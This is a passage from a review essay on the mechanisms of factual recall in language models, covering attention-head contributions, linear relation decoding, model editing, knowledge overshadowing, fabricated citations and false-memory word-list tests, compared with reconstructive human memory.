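Later work supports this order of events. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) patched the last position in four models with about 3 to 8 billion weights and 28 to 36 layers. While a model was completing a prompt about the capital of France, Agarwal replaced the vector at the last position with one from a prompt about the language of France. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from "Paris" to "French". A vector from a prompt about the capital of Japan had almost no effect in those layers.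 It began to change the answer to "Tokyo" only 10 to 16 layers after the relation had taken effect.

Agarwal then changed the relation and the subject together by patching in a vector from a prompt about the language of Japan. In the middle layers the most common result was "French", which combines the new relation with the old subject. In late layers it was "Japanese". The subject's identity was already available at its own position, where an early patch changed the answer in 90 to 100% of cases. For a stretch of middle layers, then, the last position specifies the kind of answer needed but not the answer itself. Agarwal used simple fill-in-the-blank prompts, and most of the eight types concerned word forms and opposites rather than facts about the world.

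Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, found information about the relation in the outputs of individual heads. They trained a simple classifier on what the heads add just before the model produces the object. Its accuracy at identifying which of five relations a text expressed was about 90%, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy dropped to about 65% when the classifier received only what the heads had taken from the subject's last token. Much of the information about the type of answer therefore comes from the rest of the text.

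The evidence is less clear on which components enrich the subject. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the earlier tests on 17 models. In GPT models and most of Meta's Llama models, early MLP layers mattered most, as Meng and colleagues had found. In Alibaba's Qwen models, early attention layers also contributed substantially.

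However, a component's measured importance depends partly on the test. In a small Qwen model, disabling the attention layer that seemed most important reduced the measured effect by only 8%, compared with 84% for the most important MLP layer. But a more thorough knockout of several attention layers at once had a large effect. Choe and colleagues think the results differ because information blocked at one attention layer can take another route.

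*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) describes the final step differently. When GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, was given prompts about capital cities, two heads mainly carried the word "France" itself to the last position, and a later MLP layer then shifted the vector towards "Paris". On this account, the model first identifies the subject and then applies something like a function that turns countries into capitals. For the Colosseum, heads would carry "Colosseum" rather than "Italy" to the last position. The two descriptions are compatible, since Lv and colleagues found that one of these heads could also produce some capitals directly.

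### Adding up partial answers

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) found a less selective process than the three-step account, which suggests that the model selects only the fact it needs. They calculated how much each head added to the logit of the correct answer, and split this amount by the words the head had drawn on.

*Subject heads* draw almost entirely on the subject and promote its attributes, even when these don't answer the question. Given the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one subject head still promoted "basketball". *Relation heads* draw almost entirely on the relation and promote answers of the right type. For prompts about capitals, they promoted many cities, and did so by similar amounts whichever country the prompt named. *Mixed heads* draw on both and tend to favour the correct answer. MLP layers at the last position behave much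 like relation heads.

The tokens ranked just below the correct answer show the effect of this. For the Colosseum prompt, the token with the highest logit was "Italy", followed by "Albania" and "Rome". Albania is a country with no connection to the Colosseum, and Rome is connected to it but isn't a country. For the Eiffel Tower, the order was "France", "Belgium" and "Paris". Looking up a single record would not explain why such words rank so highly.

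Partial answers can add up to a correct one. In a small example with invented numbers and a three-token vocabulary, subject heads add 2 to the logits of Italy and Rome, while relation heads add 2 to those of Italy and France.

| | Italy | France | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added by subject heads | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Added by relation heads | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total logit | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Probability | 79% | 11% | 11% |
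| Probability without subject heads | 47% | 47% | 6% |

Softmax gives Italy a probability of e⁴ / (e⁴ + e² + e²) = 54.6 / 69.4, or about 79%. Italy leads only when both groups of heads contribute. It would tie with Rome at about 47% each if only the subject heads contributed, and with France if only the relation heads did. In the second case, the model would name a country without any evidence about the Colosseum.

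Relation heads also promote some answers more than others, in a pattern that stays much the same from one subject to the next. Suppose they add 3 to France instead of 2. With the full contribution from the subject heads, Italy is still the most likely answer, at 67% to France's 24%. If the subject heads add only 1 to Italy and Rome, Italy and France tie at 47%. If they add nothing, France becomes the most likely answer, at 71%. As information about the subject weakens, the answer shifts towards the one the relation heads promote most, which matches the first two predictions of reconstructive memory theory.

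This last step is a deduction, since Chughtai and colleagues, like Meng's and Geva's groups, studied facts that the model knew. They worked mainly with a small model, Pythia-2.8b, and 106 prompts covering ten relations. They found the same types of head in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, but describe the boundaries between types as somewhat arbitrary. Preliminary results also suggest that the output of relation heads depends more on the subject in larger models.

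Evidence from newer models supports the general idea that separate effects add up. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) studied facts that change over time in four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. For example, "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" should end with "Real Madrid", but for 2020 the answer is "Juventus". Knockouts showed that the year affects the answer by two routes. The year changes the subject's vector in early to middle layers, and the last position attends directly to the year from the middle layers onwards. For most prompts, the models used both routes, and their effects added up.

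Niwa and colleagues also copied the subject's vector from a prompt with one year into the same prompt with another year. This raised the logit of the first year's answer, lowered that of the second year's, and had little effect on the subject's other answers. A general "2010" adjustment, estimated from other subjects, produced at most about a quarter of the effect. The model therefore builds the vector for "Cristiano Ronaldo" anew for each prompt rather than fetching a fixed entry, and the words before the name help determine which facts the vector makes available.

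### Does the sum combine a prior with evidence?

The worked example has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies prior expectations by fit with the evidence, as in the choice between "pear" and "bear". Adding logits before softmax also amounts to multiplying, because eᵃ⁺ᵇ = eᵃ × eᵇ:

P(answer) ∝ e^(relation heads' contribution) × e^(subject heads' contribution)

P(answer | evidence) ∝ prior × fit with the evidence

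The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". In the original example, the relation heads alone give Italy 47%, France 47% and Rome 6%, which can serve as the prior. The subject heads then multiply the values for Italy and Rome by e², or about 7.4, and leave France unchanged. The results are about 3.46 for Italy and 0.47 each for France and Rome. Dividing each by the total gives the same probabilities as before: 79% for Italy and 11% each for France and Rome.

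This does not show that the heads compute a prior or weigh evidence. Any system that adds scores and applies softmax fits the same pattern, including a spam filter that adds points for suspicious words. The algebra also works with the labels swapped, so that the subject heads supply the prior and the relation heads supply the evidence.

The Bayesian description is informative about the model only if the sizes of the heads' contributions also fit it. The relation heads' contributions should reflect how often each country is the right answer to such questions. The subject heads' contributions should be smaller for subjects that the model has seen little about, just as the weight on a memory trace shrinks when the trace is unreliable. Chughtai and colleagues set out to show the weaker claim that separate mechanisms exist and add up. Mixed heads also make the division less clear, because they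 combine both sources.

The last layer may also pull the model towards common answers, independently of both groups of heads. Lv and colleagues found that this layer reduced the probability of correct answers in every model they studied. Its attention heads promoted frequent tokens, and its MLP layer moved the vector towards an average of the tokens in the training text. They interpret this as protection against overconfidence, because training heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The effect resembles a prior over words in general rather than over countries.

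### Relations that work like a formula

For some relations, researchers can replace most of the retrieval process with one multiplication and one addition. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested this formula:

object ≈ W × subject + b

Here "subject" is the vector at the last token of the subject's name, usually taken from a middle layer of the network, and "object" is the vector from which the model produces its answer. Each relation has its own matrix W and vector b, which are the same for every subject. If the relation "in the country of" is linear in this sense, the same W and b should map the Colosseum's vector to Italy's and the Eiffel Tower's to France's.

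Hernandez and colleagues calculated W by working out how small changes to the subject's vector would alter the object's vector in the working model, and averaging the results over eight examples. They did not train W to give correct answers. They scaled it up because it underestimated the size of the changes. Then they applied the formula to new subjects and checked whether it gave the same first token as the full model.

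The researchers also used the formula in reverse, to calculate how to change a subject's vector so that the model gives a different answer. For example, the right change to the vector for "Miles Davis" should make the model complete "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar" instead of "trumpet". They counted how often the calculated change produced the new answer.

They tested 47 relations, mostly in GPT-J, including facts, common-sense knowledge, stereotypes and word forms. For almost half of the relations, the formula's output matched the model's for more than 60% of subjects. The formula worked much less well on the subject's token vector before the early layers had added anything, which supports the enrichment step. It also failed for some relations, such as naming a company's chief executive, even though they tested only facts that the model got right. Models therefore retrieve similar-looking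 facts in different ways.

Later studies revised earlier findings about how common linear relations are. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports that tests with more examples per relation found linear structure even in the vectors that represent possible answers, where Hernandez and colleagues had not found it. A correct first choice scored 1, a correct second choice ½, and so on. In the best layer, the average score ranged from 0.44 for facts about films to 0.69 for facts about people. But according to *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026), how linear a relation appears varies with the model, the layer and the wording of the prompt.

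The other change concerns what the matrices represent. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) applied each relation's formula to the subjects of every other relation. Many formulas worked for more than one relation. For example, the formulas for a capital city's country and a food's country both picked out a general "country of" property. The formulas overlapped so much that the researchers could replace the 47 matrices, about 788 million numbers in total, with a shared structure of under a million numbers and still be more accurate than the method of Hernandez and colleagues.

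In such a formula, W and b are general knowledge, since they are the same for every subject. Anything particular to the Colosseum has to be in its vector. If the vector for an obscure building is close to that of an average building, the formula will produce something close to the average answer for buildings, which may affect how readily a model fabricates. People likewise remember the size of an unfamiliar vegetable as close to the average for vegetables, but in the formula the effect follows from linear arithmetic, so we don't need a theory of memory to explain it.

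### Is a fact stored where an edit can change it?

Meng and colleagues supported their view of where facts are stored by editing a fact in a model. They reasoned that if a middle MLP layer stores the link between a subject and its attributes, changing that layer's weights should change the fact. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second matrix in an MLP layer as a store of keys and values. The key is the pattern that the layer produces for a subject, such as the Space Needle, and the value is the vector that the layer then adds to the residual stream.

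ROME first finds a value that makes the model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. It then calculates a change to the matrix that links the key to this new value while disturbing other links as little as possible. In a standard test with 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time after an edit. But ordinary retraining of a single layer achieved 99.6%, so a high success rate alone is weak evidence of where the original fact was stored.

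Peter Hase and colleagues raised a more serious objection in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). As Geva and colleagues report, the paper showed that editing weights far from where tracing had located a fact can still change it. The layers that work best for editing often differ from those that tracing identifies. An edit may override the original fact on its way to the answer without altering the stored fact. Chughtai and colleagues mention a related suspicion, that ROME only adds a "loud" new fact that drowns out the old one.

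Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, offer an explanation for the mismatch. They studied 2,000 facts in each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". First, they froze the subject's vector after a given layer and fed the frozen version to all later layers, to find the earliest layer at which the model could still answer correctly. On average, this was around layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen.

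Next, they looked for the layers that the subject's vector needed to pass through. To skip a layer, they replaced the vector there with one from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the skipped layers to process Merkel. Most facts required several layers, often not next to each other. A third of the routes in Llama and 79% of those in Qwen skipped at least one layer.

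For more than 80% of facts in Llama and in Qwen, Hochman and colleagues also found at least one other set of layers that could produce the answer. These routes were longer and ran through deeper layers. On this view, an edit can succeed at any step that retrieval depends on, whether or not the fact is stored there. Hochman and colleagues caution that models may not use the longer routes in normal operation, because the routes appeared only when the researchers interfered with the network.

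If this is right, a language model stores a fact across more than one location, as the brain does with a memory trace in the account of Schacter and colleagues. But distributed storage does not by itself make recall reconstructive, since a computer can split a recording across several disks and still play it back exactly.

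## Do models fill gaps in their knowledge with typical answers?

Researchers can study how a system fills gaps by asking about something it cannot have stored. A person who has never seen a chayote can only guess from what they know about vegetables. Researchers can put language models in a similar position by asking about invented subjects. If models recall facts by reconstruction, their wrong answers should be typical of the subject's category, and they should rely more on typical answers when they have learned less about the subject.

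### Questions about things that do not exist

In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) created a test called SyntHal by inventing 200 subjects for each of 15 relations. They asked four models questions such as "What country is Tedoso Hall in?" and told them to answer with a short phrase. A search of Wikipedia and Wikidata found possible matches for only 5 of the 3,000 questions. Because Tedoso Hall doesn't exist, any country a model names is a fabrication, and the model should decline to answer.

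The four models had 7 to 8 billion weights each but fabricated answers at very different rates. On average, Qwen2.5 did so 87% of the time, Gemma 64%, Mistral 48% and Llama 3.1 21%. One answer placed Tedoso Hall in the United States, and another placed an invented star in Scorpius. When asked for the chief executive of "Dalete Systems", one model answered "Golan Vekstein", who appears to be invented too.

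Lu and colleagues suspected that models fabricate answers more easily for some relations than for others. The formula for a linear relation uses the same W and b for every subject, so it gives an output for any input. Even the vector for a building that doesn't exist may produce an output that corresponds to a country. Where no such formula works, the model needs information about the particular subject, and may more easily detect that this information is missing.

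To measure how linear a relation is, the researchers took a model's vectors for real pairs, such as Colosseum and Italy. They used three quarters of the pairs to find the W and b that best turned subject vectors into object vectors, and tested the result on the remaining quarter:

linearity = average of [cos(W × subject + b, object) − cos(subject, object)]

The cosine, or cos, measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The score is how much the formula raises the cosine compared with leaving the subject's vector as it is. If the cosine rises from 0.05 to 0.95, for example, the score is 0.9. In Lu and colleagues' examples, a landmark's country scores 0.94, a star's constellation 0.92 and a company's chief executive 0.62.

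In all four models, the more linear a relation was, the more often the model fabricated an answer instead of declining. The correlations ranged from .58 for Llama to .84 for Mistral, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The sample was small, at fifteen relations, but the correlation stayed positive whichever relation the researchers left out.

Linear relations may also differ from others in how many answers they allow. There are only a few continents, whereas a chief executive could have almost any name. A relation with a few common answers may be easy to fit with a linear formula and also easy to guess, so the ease of guessing, rather than the formula, might cause the fabrication. Lu and colleagues warn that they cannot fully separate these two explanations. They calculated an *effective number* of answers for each relation. If the relation links landmarks to countries, for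 example, this number is 4 when four countries are equally common but close to 1 when one of the four accounts for 97% of landmarks. When they controlled for the logarithm of this number, linearity no longer had a statistically significant effect on fabrication (p = 0.09), though it did in five analyses with other controls.

The simpler interpretation is that models fabricate answers when a relation has obvious defaults. This would fit reconstructive memory theory at least as well, because a schema is most useful when most things of a kind are alike.

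Telling the models to say "I don't know" unless they knew the answer cut fabrication to between 0 and 4%. Similarly, people retelling Bartlett's story made far fewer errors when Gauld and Stephenson stressed accuracy.

### Wrong answers about real things

Lu and colleagues also asked about real subjects. Of 13,960 answers that differed from the recorded one, 81% were plausible, meaning they named a real thing of the right type. For example, one model credited Nike with developing a camera fitting called the iISO flash shoe. More linear relations had a larger share of plausible errors, with correlations of .75 to .82.

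For less linear relations, the models more often made people up. One gave the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin as "Salomon Menuhin". The researchers counted this as implausible because no publicly known person has that name. But a schema of families would supply a father who shares his son's surname, so their measure understates how typical such errors were. It also overstates how typical other errors were, because any real country counts as a plausible answer to a question about a country, even a country with few landmarks. The measure shows that models usually fill a gap with the right type of thing, which is less than the first prediction requires.

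When the models did answer, they were also more accurate about linear relations. Lu and colleagues speculate that models can learn such relations from fewer examples. If so, the same general knowledge that helps models with real landmarks leads them to fabricate facts about invented ones, much as the pull towards the average improves people's memory for sizes but misleads them about an apple of unusual size. Knowing little about a relation could also make it look less linear, because the model's subject vectors would contain little that any formula could use.

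A multiple-choice experiment gives more direct evidence that models favor familiar answers. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois over the correct answer, Marie de' Medici, who gets fewer page views on Wikipedia. Changing how famous the wrong options were while keeping the questions the same greatly changed accuracy.

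### A common association displaces a rarer one

A model may also know something about a subject and still give an answer that belongs to a better-known one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this *knowledge overshadowing* in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*. When asked for a very famous African researcher in machine learning, a Qwen model answered with Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. DeepSeek-V3 attributed Yi Tay's paper "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures" to Kaplan, the author of a better-known paper on scaling laws.

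Their formal set-up has two groups of statements that share some of their wording. In the popular group, which has m statements, the shared words and some distinguishing words lead to answer A. In the rare group, which has n statements, the same shared words and different distinguishing words lead to answer B. Overshadowing occurs when the model reads a prompt from the rare group and answers A. In the question about the researcher, "African" is the distinguishing word. The rate of overshadowing is

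R = P(A | prompt from the rare group) / P(A | prompt from the popular group)

Dividing by the probability that the model answers A to popular prompts adjusts for how well it has learned the popular answer. A model that answers A to 90% of popular prompts and 45% of rare ones has an R of 0.5.

To control m and n exactly, Zhang and colleagues trained models on statements made of random tokens. They varied the ratio m/n from 2 to 100 and found that R rose in a straight line with its logarithm:

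R = a × log(m/n) + b

Here a and b are constants estimated from the data. On such a line, going from 2 to 10 popular statements per rare one adds as much overshadowing as going from 10 to 50. The line cannot continue indefinitely, because a model is unlikely to give answer A more often when that answer is wrong than when it is right.

R also rose with the logarithm of the prompt's length relative to the length of the distinguishing words. For example, when a short question described a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box, GPT-4o correctly gave the chance of finding it alive as 0%. When a longer description of the experiment surrounded the word "dead", it answered 50%, as in the famous version with a living cat. R rose with the logarithm of model size too, from 160 million to 13 billion weights. The lines estimated from random tokens also predicted overshadowing in models fine-tuned on invented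 facts in ordinary English, with an average error of 8% of the observed rate.

Bayes' rule suggests why popularity and length matter. If a model ignored the distinguishing words, it could rely only on how often the shared words lead to each answer, and the probability of A would be m / (m + n). This is 67% when the ratio of m to n is 2 to 1, 83% at 5 to 1 and 99% at 100 to 1. A higher ratio strengthens the expectation of A, and a short distinguishing phrase in a long prompt provides weaker evidence against it, so both should move the answer towards the typical one. The second prediction leads us to expect this law, but the law isn't specific to a theory of memory, because these frequencies would influence any system that learned to predict the next token.

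When a model gives a typical answer instead of the correct one, the correct answer can sometimes still be recovered. Zhang and colleagues compared a model's predictions with and without the distinguishing words in the prompt, then favoured the tokens that those words had made more likely. On questions about the dates of invented events, this raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B from 41% to 65%.

### Overshadowing inside the network

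In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) tracked overshadowing during the training of four Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. They also used random tokens, and each prompt had four shared tokens and one distinguishing token. In many settings, the overshadowing rate approached 100% early in training and eventually fell to zero.

They explain this in terms of the *loss*, the measure of error that training reduces. At first, popular facts account for most of the loss, so training mainly improves the model's answers about those. Once the model has learned the popular facts, rare facts make up a much larger share of the remaining loss, and training starts to correct the model's mistakes about them.

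As overshadowing declined, some attention heads began to give the distinguishing token more than 20% of their attention, the share each of five tokens would get if attention were spread evenly. When overshadowing grew, some of these heads lost their focus on it. In one network, a head in layer 5 passed information about the distinguishing token to the next MLP layer, and from that layer on the rare answer ranked above the popular one. In another example, Huang and colleagues cut connections in Pythia-410M that did little to distinguish the rare prompt from the popular one. The model then gave the rare answer instead of the popular one.

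This fits the additive account of recall, in which the model gives the answer that suits the general question unless other heads contribute enough information about the particular subject. But it makes overshadowing look less like a faded memory, because the word "African" was in the context window, where the model could read it. A person who made the same mistake might have read the question carelessly.

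### A formula for how well models recall references

The studies with random tokens control exactly what a model has learned, but they use artificial facts. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested recall of real publications. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from energy, with more than eight million works in the OpenAlex catalogue, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. The models produced 8,913 references. Software checked each one's title, authors, year, venue and identifier against online catalogues, and another model judged whether it was relevant. Multiplying the two results gave a quality score between 0 and 1, which followed this formula:

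quality = σ(α log P + β log S + γ)

P is the number of weights in the model, in billions, and S is the number of works on the topic, which stands in for how much the model has read about it. The logarithms are to base 10. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The best fit had α = 1.48, β = 0.46 and γ = −5.19. For a model with 8 billion weights and a topic with 10,000 works, the sum in the brackets is 1.34 + 1.84 − 5.19 = −2.01, which gives a quality of 0.12. The formula gives these values for two sizes of model:

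| Weights in the model | Topic with 10,000 works | Topic with 1 million works |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 405 billion | 0.62 | 0.81 |

The researchers fitted the formula to 16 models that had known sizes and used all their weights for every token, which some newer designs do not. Size and topic together explained 60% of the variation in quality, and size alone explained 42%. Training probably accounts for much of the rest, since Llama models tended to do better than Gemma and Qwen models of similar size. In 37 of all 38 models, quality tended to be higher for topics with more works.

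Smith and colleagues motivate the formula with the idea of interference. A network represents more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, an arrangement called *superposition*. The vectors for different concepts must then overlap, so when the network reads out one concept, it also picks up traces of the others:

readout = the concept's own signal + its overlap with all other concepts

In a space with N dimensions, two random vectors of length 1 typically overlap by about 1/√N. This is 0.1 for 100 dimensions and 0.01 for 10,000, so larger models, which have more dimensions, should have less interference. Concepts that appear often in training should have stronger signals. On this account, a model recalls a concept when its signal exceeds the interference. The logarithm of the ratio of signal to interference equals the logarithm of the signal minus the logarithm of the interference. If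 signal strength grows as a power of frequency and the number of usable dimensions grows as a power of model size, this difference becomes the weighted sum in the formula. Smith and colleagues chose the S-shaped curve for convenience and say that their data are consistent with this explanation but do not rule out others.

Interference of this kind explains when recall fails, but not what the model answers instead. Random overlaps should produce random errors, but the weakest models filled gaps in their knowledge with a few stock answers. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 surnames for the first authors of 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. Stronger models often named a real paper and got some of its details wrong. This contrast is the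 best evidence here for the second prediction, because the models that knew least made errors that were more stereotyped as well as more frequent.

The scores come with two caveats. First, the lead author, Matthew Smith, co-founded the company whose software checked the references. His co-authors compared the software with human raters without him; its verdicts matched theirs 94% of the time, and it never accepted a fabricated reference. Second, each model chose which papers to list and could pick those it could recall best, so its score may overstate how well it would recall a paper someone else picked.

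### Do larger models make more of these errors or fewer?

Zhang and colleagues found more overshadowing in larger models, whereas Smith and colleagues found that larger models had better recall. The two results do not directly contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues measured how often one particular wrong answer displaced the right one, at a fixed ratio of popular to rare statements. Smith and colleagues measured the overall quality of references that the models chose themselves.

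Timing may explain part of the difference. Huang and colleagues found that larger models began to overshadow rare facts earlier, because they generalized faster from the popular ones, but also recovered faster. Larger models could therefore look worse than smaller ones early in training and better later. A larger dataset also made overshadowing start earlier, but it slowed the recovery. Huang and colleagues suggest that models trained on trillions of tokens may never get enough training on rare facts to recover fully. Timing cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Zhang and colleagues report that they trained their models until they stopped improving, and by then, going by Huang's results, overshadowing should have disappeared.

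Another possibility is that larger models know more about particular things but still favor popular answers. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) tested this by asking models which of two things had the higher value on some numerical measure. When the more famous one was also the correct answer, models of all sizes were about 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to get it right. The effect of a model's own knowledge of the numbers grew with model size, to a factor of about 1.5 in the largest models. In the Bayesian formula, the expectation would stay much the same while the trace became more reliable.

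If models fill gaps in their knowledge with typical answers, their errors should shift towards rarer facts as the models get larger. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a 2023 study of the BLOOM family of models, in which accuracy on rare facts rose in step with the logarithm of model size. Smith and colleagues found a similar pattern in the citation counts of papers that models recalled correctly. The papers recalled by Llama 3.1 8B had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the version with 405 billion weights. But even the best model in their study, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change and only 0.43 on rural school dropout. By their formula, a model would need tens of trillions of weights to raise the second score to 0.90.

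### Which parts of a reference go wrong?

Researchers can check each part of a reference separately, and some parts are easier to guess than others. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked models to supply it. Of 24,518 responses, 55% named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes. The figure was 35% for the five models released in 2026.

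Models often name a real paper but get its authors wrong. In 7,581 responses, the model gave a real title with an identifier that led to the same paper. The journal was correct in 97% of these and the year in 96%, but the author list in only 52%. When the list was wrong, the model had usually got the first author right and invented the others. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named real papers about equally often, at 78% and 77%, but Opus got the authors right in 79% of those cases and Sonnet in 29%.

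*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in nine open models that produced 108,000 references on computer science. Author names were the least accurate field in every model. When asked for 15 references at once, no model got more than 14% of the author lists right, while the best one got 40% of the titles right. Accuracy on identifiers varied more. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) summarizes earlier studies in which identifiers were the least accurate field and titles the most accurate, but one model that Chen and colleagues tested got more identifiers right than titles.

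The error rate for author lists is high partly because Topaz and colleagues counted a list as wrong if it contained a single wrong name. If a model got each of five names right 88% of the time, independently of the others, it would get the whole list right only 53% of the time. But independent errors would affect the first author as often as the rest. A likelier reason that models get the first author right more often is that papers often refer to each other by first author and year alone, so the other names appear much less often in training data. The trace of a paper would then be stronger for some details than for others.

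Chen and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on Qwen2.5-32B's internal vectors to detect whether a given field of a reference, such as the author or year, was wrong. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored 0.81 to 0.92 on their own fields but only 0.46 to 0.59 on other fields. The classifiers therefore found no single internal signal of a false reference.

A model that names the correct journal for a paper may not remember it. Much work on a medical topic appears in a few journals, so the model could guess the journal from the title, just as someone who never noticed the typewriter in Brewer and Treyens's office could still list it. Coauthors are much harder to guess. Steyvers and Hemmer tested people who had not seen the photographs. A similar test for models would measure how often a model can guess the journal and year of a paper published after its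 training ended.

### Are false references made from parts of real ones?

People sometimes make *memory conjunction errors*, in which they combine parts of different memories, such as one person's face and another's name. *Age-related changes in susceptibility to false memories in different tasks* lists experiments that produced these errors with words, faces and names, and autobiographical memories. It attributes these errors to different causes than the false memories in the DRM task, which come from similarity of meaning.

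A related error occurs in memory for positions. In *Forgetting What Was Where*, people saw several objects and later had to return them to their original places. They often remembered an object correctly but put it where another had been. Because they did this more often than guessing would explain, the paper concludes that they had kept the objects and the places but lost the links between them. Schacter and colleagues describe a memory trace as consisting of such links.

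Many false references look like gaps filled with typical details. According to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an early study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 found that fabricated references often paired real authors with titles that do not exist. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes titles that nearly paraphrase real ones and author lists made up of surnames common in the field.

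İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, examined the reference lists of 50 survey papers about language models. Only 13 of 9,012 references were fabricated, and 11 of these came from two papers. İlter calls nine of the 13 *chimeric*, meaning that they combine plausible details, some taken from real publications, into a reference to a publication that does not exist. For example, one cites "Large Language Models Have General Value-Based Biases" in *Patterns* (2022). It keeps the gist, year and first author (Schramowski) of a real paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, whose longer title mentions human-like biases about right and wrong. However, the real coauthors Cigdem Turan and Nico Andersen appear as "Ceyda Turan" and "Nora Andersen".

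A larger sample suggests the opposite. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) classified 100 fabricated references from papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. He judged 66 to be wholly invented and 27 to be a mixture of real and false parts. But he classified them alone, and the line between the categories is not sharp. For example, one reference he judged wholly invented, by "John Smith and Jane Doe", cites a real journal. The references in both samples come from published papers, so people may have edited them or removed the most obvious fakes. Nobody recorded which model wrote them, if any did.

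A false reference made entirely of real parts may not result from a model losing the links between them. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) describes one with a real title, venue and identifier but the wrong authors, all of them prominent in computing education. A model could have mixed up two stored papers, or it could have filled a gap with well-known names, as it might assume that an office contains books. To tell these apart, researchers would have to compare the errors with chance, as the study of objects and places did. If models mix up stored papers, the wrong coauthors should come together from one related paper more often than the popularity of their names would predict.

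## Do models misremember text they have just been given?

Models produce invented references from their weights, which may store a fact poorly or not at all. When the text is in the context window, the model has access to the exact words as it answers. In the Bayesian formula, this is like having a trace with almost no uncertainty, so w is close to 1 and general knowledge should hardly affect the answer. Reconstructive memory theory therefore predicts few errors here, and any that occur need an explanation other than a faded trace.

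### Word lists with a missing word

People who hear a list of words such as *bed*, *rest* and *tired* often report hearing "sleep", even though it was not on the list. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on this task, known as the DRM task. The first message of a conversation contained 12 published word lists. Each of the next 168 messages named one word, and the model had to answer "Z" if the word was on a list and "M" if it was not. The study used 30 versions of the instructions and layout because such details can change a model's answers. The table shows how often six open models accepted words that were not on any list.

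| Model | Missing theme words accepted | Other new words accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 20.2% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.1% | 0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2 72B | 0% | 0% |

With the same lists, people accept the missing theme words about 70% of the time. The three larger models accepted almost none. Only the smaller Gemma and Llama models made the same error as people, and they made it much less often. Qwen2 7B accepted the most theme words, but it accepted other new words just as often, so it was biased toward answering "Z".

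Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4.1 a list of 120 words on eight themes, then tested it on 48 words, half of them new. It recognized every word from the list. It also accepted 11.4% of the theme words that were not on the list, or about one per test, compared with 5.3% of other new words. Solving arithmetic problems before the test did not affect its recognition of the listed words, as expected when the list stays in the context window. Cao and colleagues call the result highly consistent with the human effect, but while it goes in the same direction, it is only about a sixth of the size.

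The two studies differ on which models make this error. In the first, small models made it and large ones resisted it. In the second, GPT-4.1 made it, while Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B accepted no missing theme words. Llama and Mistral took the test only once per condition, with a single version of the instructions, so the difference may come from how the instructions were worded.

Both studies also used published lists. Many psychology papers print these lists with the missing word, so a model may have learned in training that "sleep" is the word to reject. Frequently seeing "sleep" beside the list could instead have strengthened the association and made the error more likely. Newer models often recognize experiments. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of studies that use language models to simulate social behaviour, gave six recent models the instructions from 576 such studies. The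 models correctly inferred the simulation's purpose in 65.2% of cases. For the DRM task, new lists on new themes would avoid the problem.

### More overlap, more false alarms

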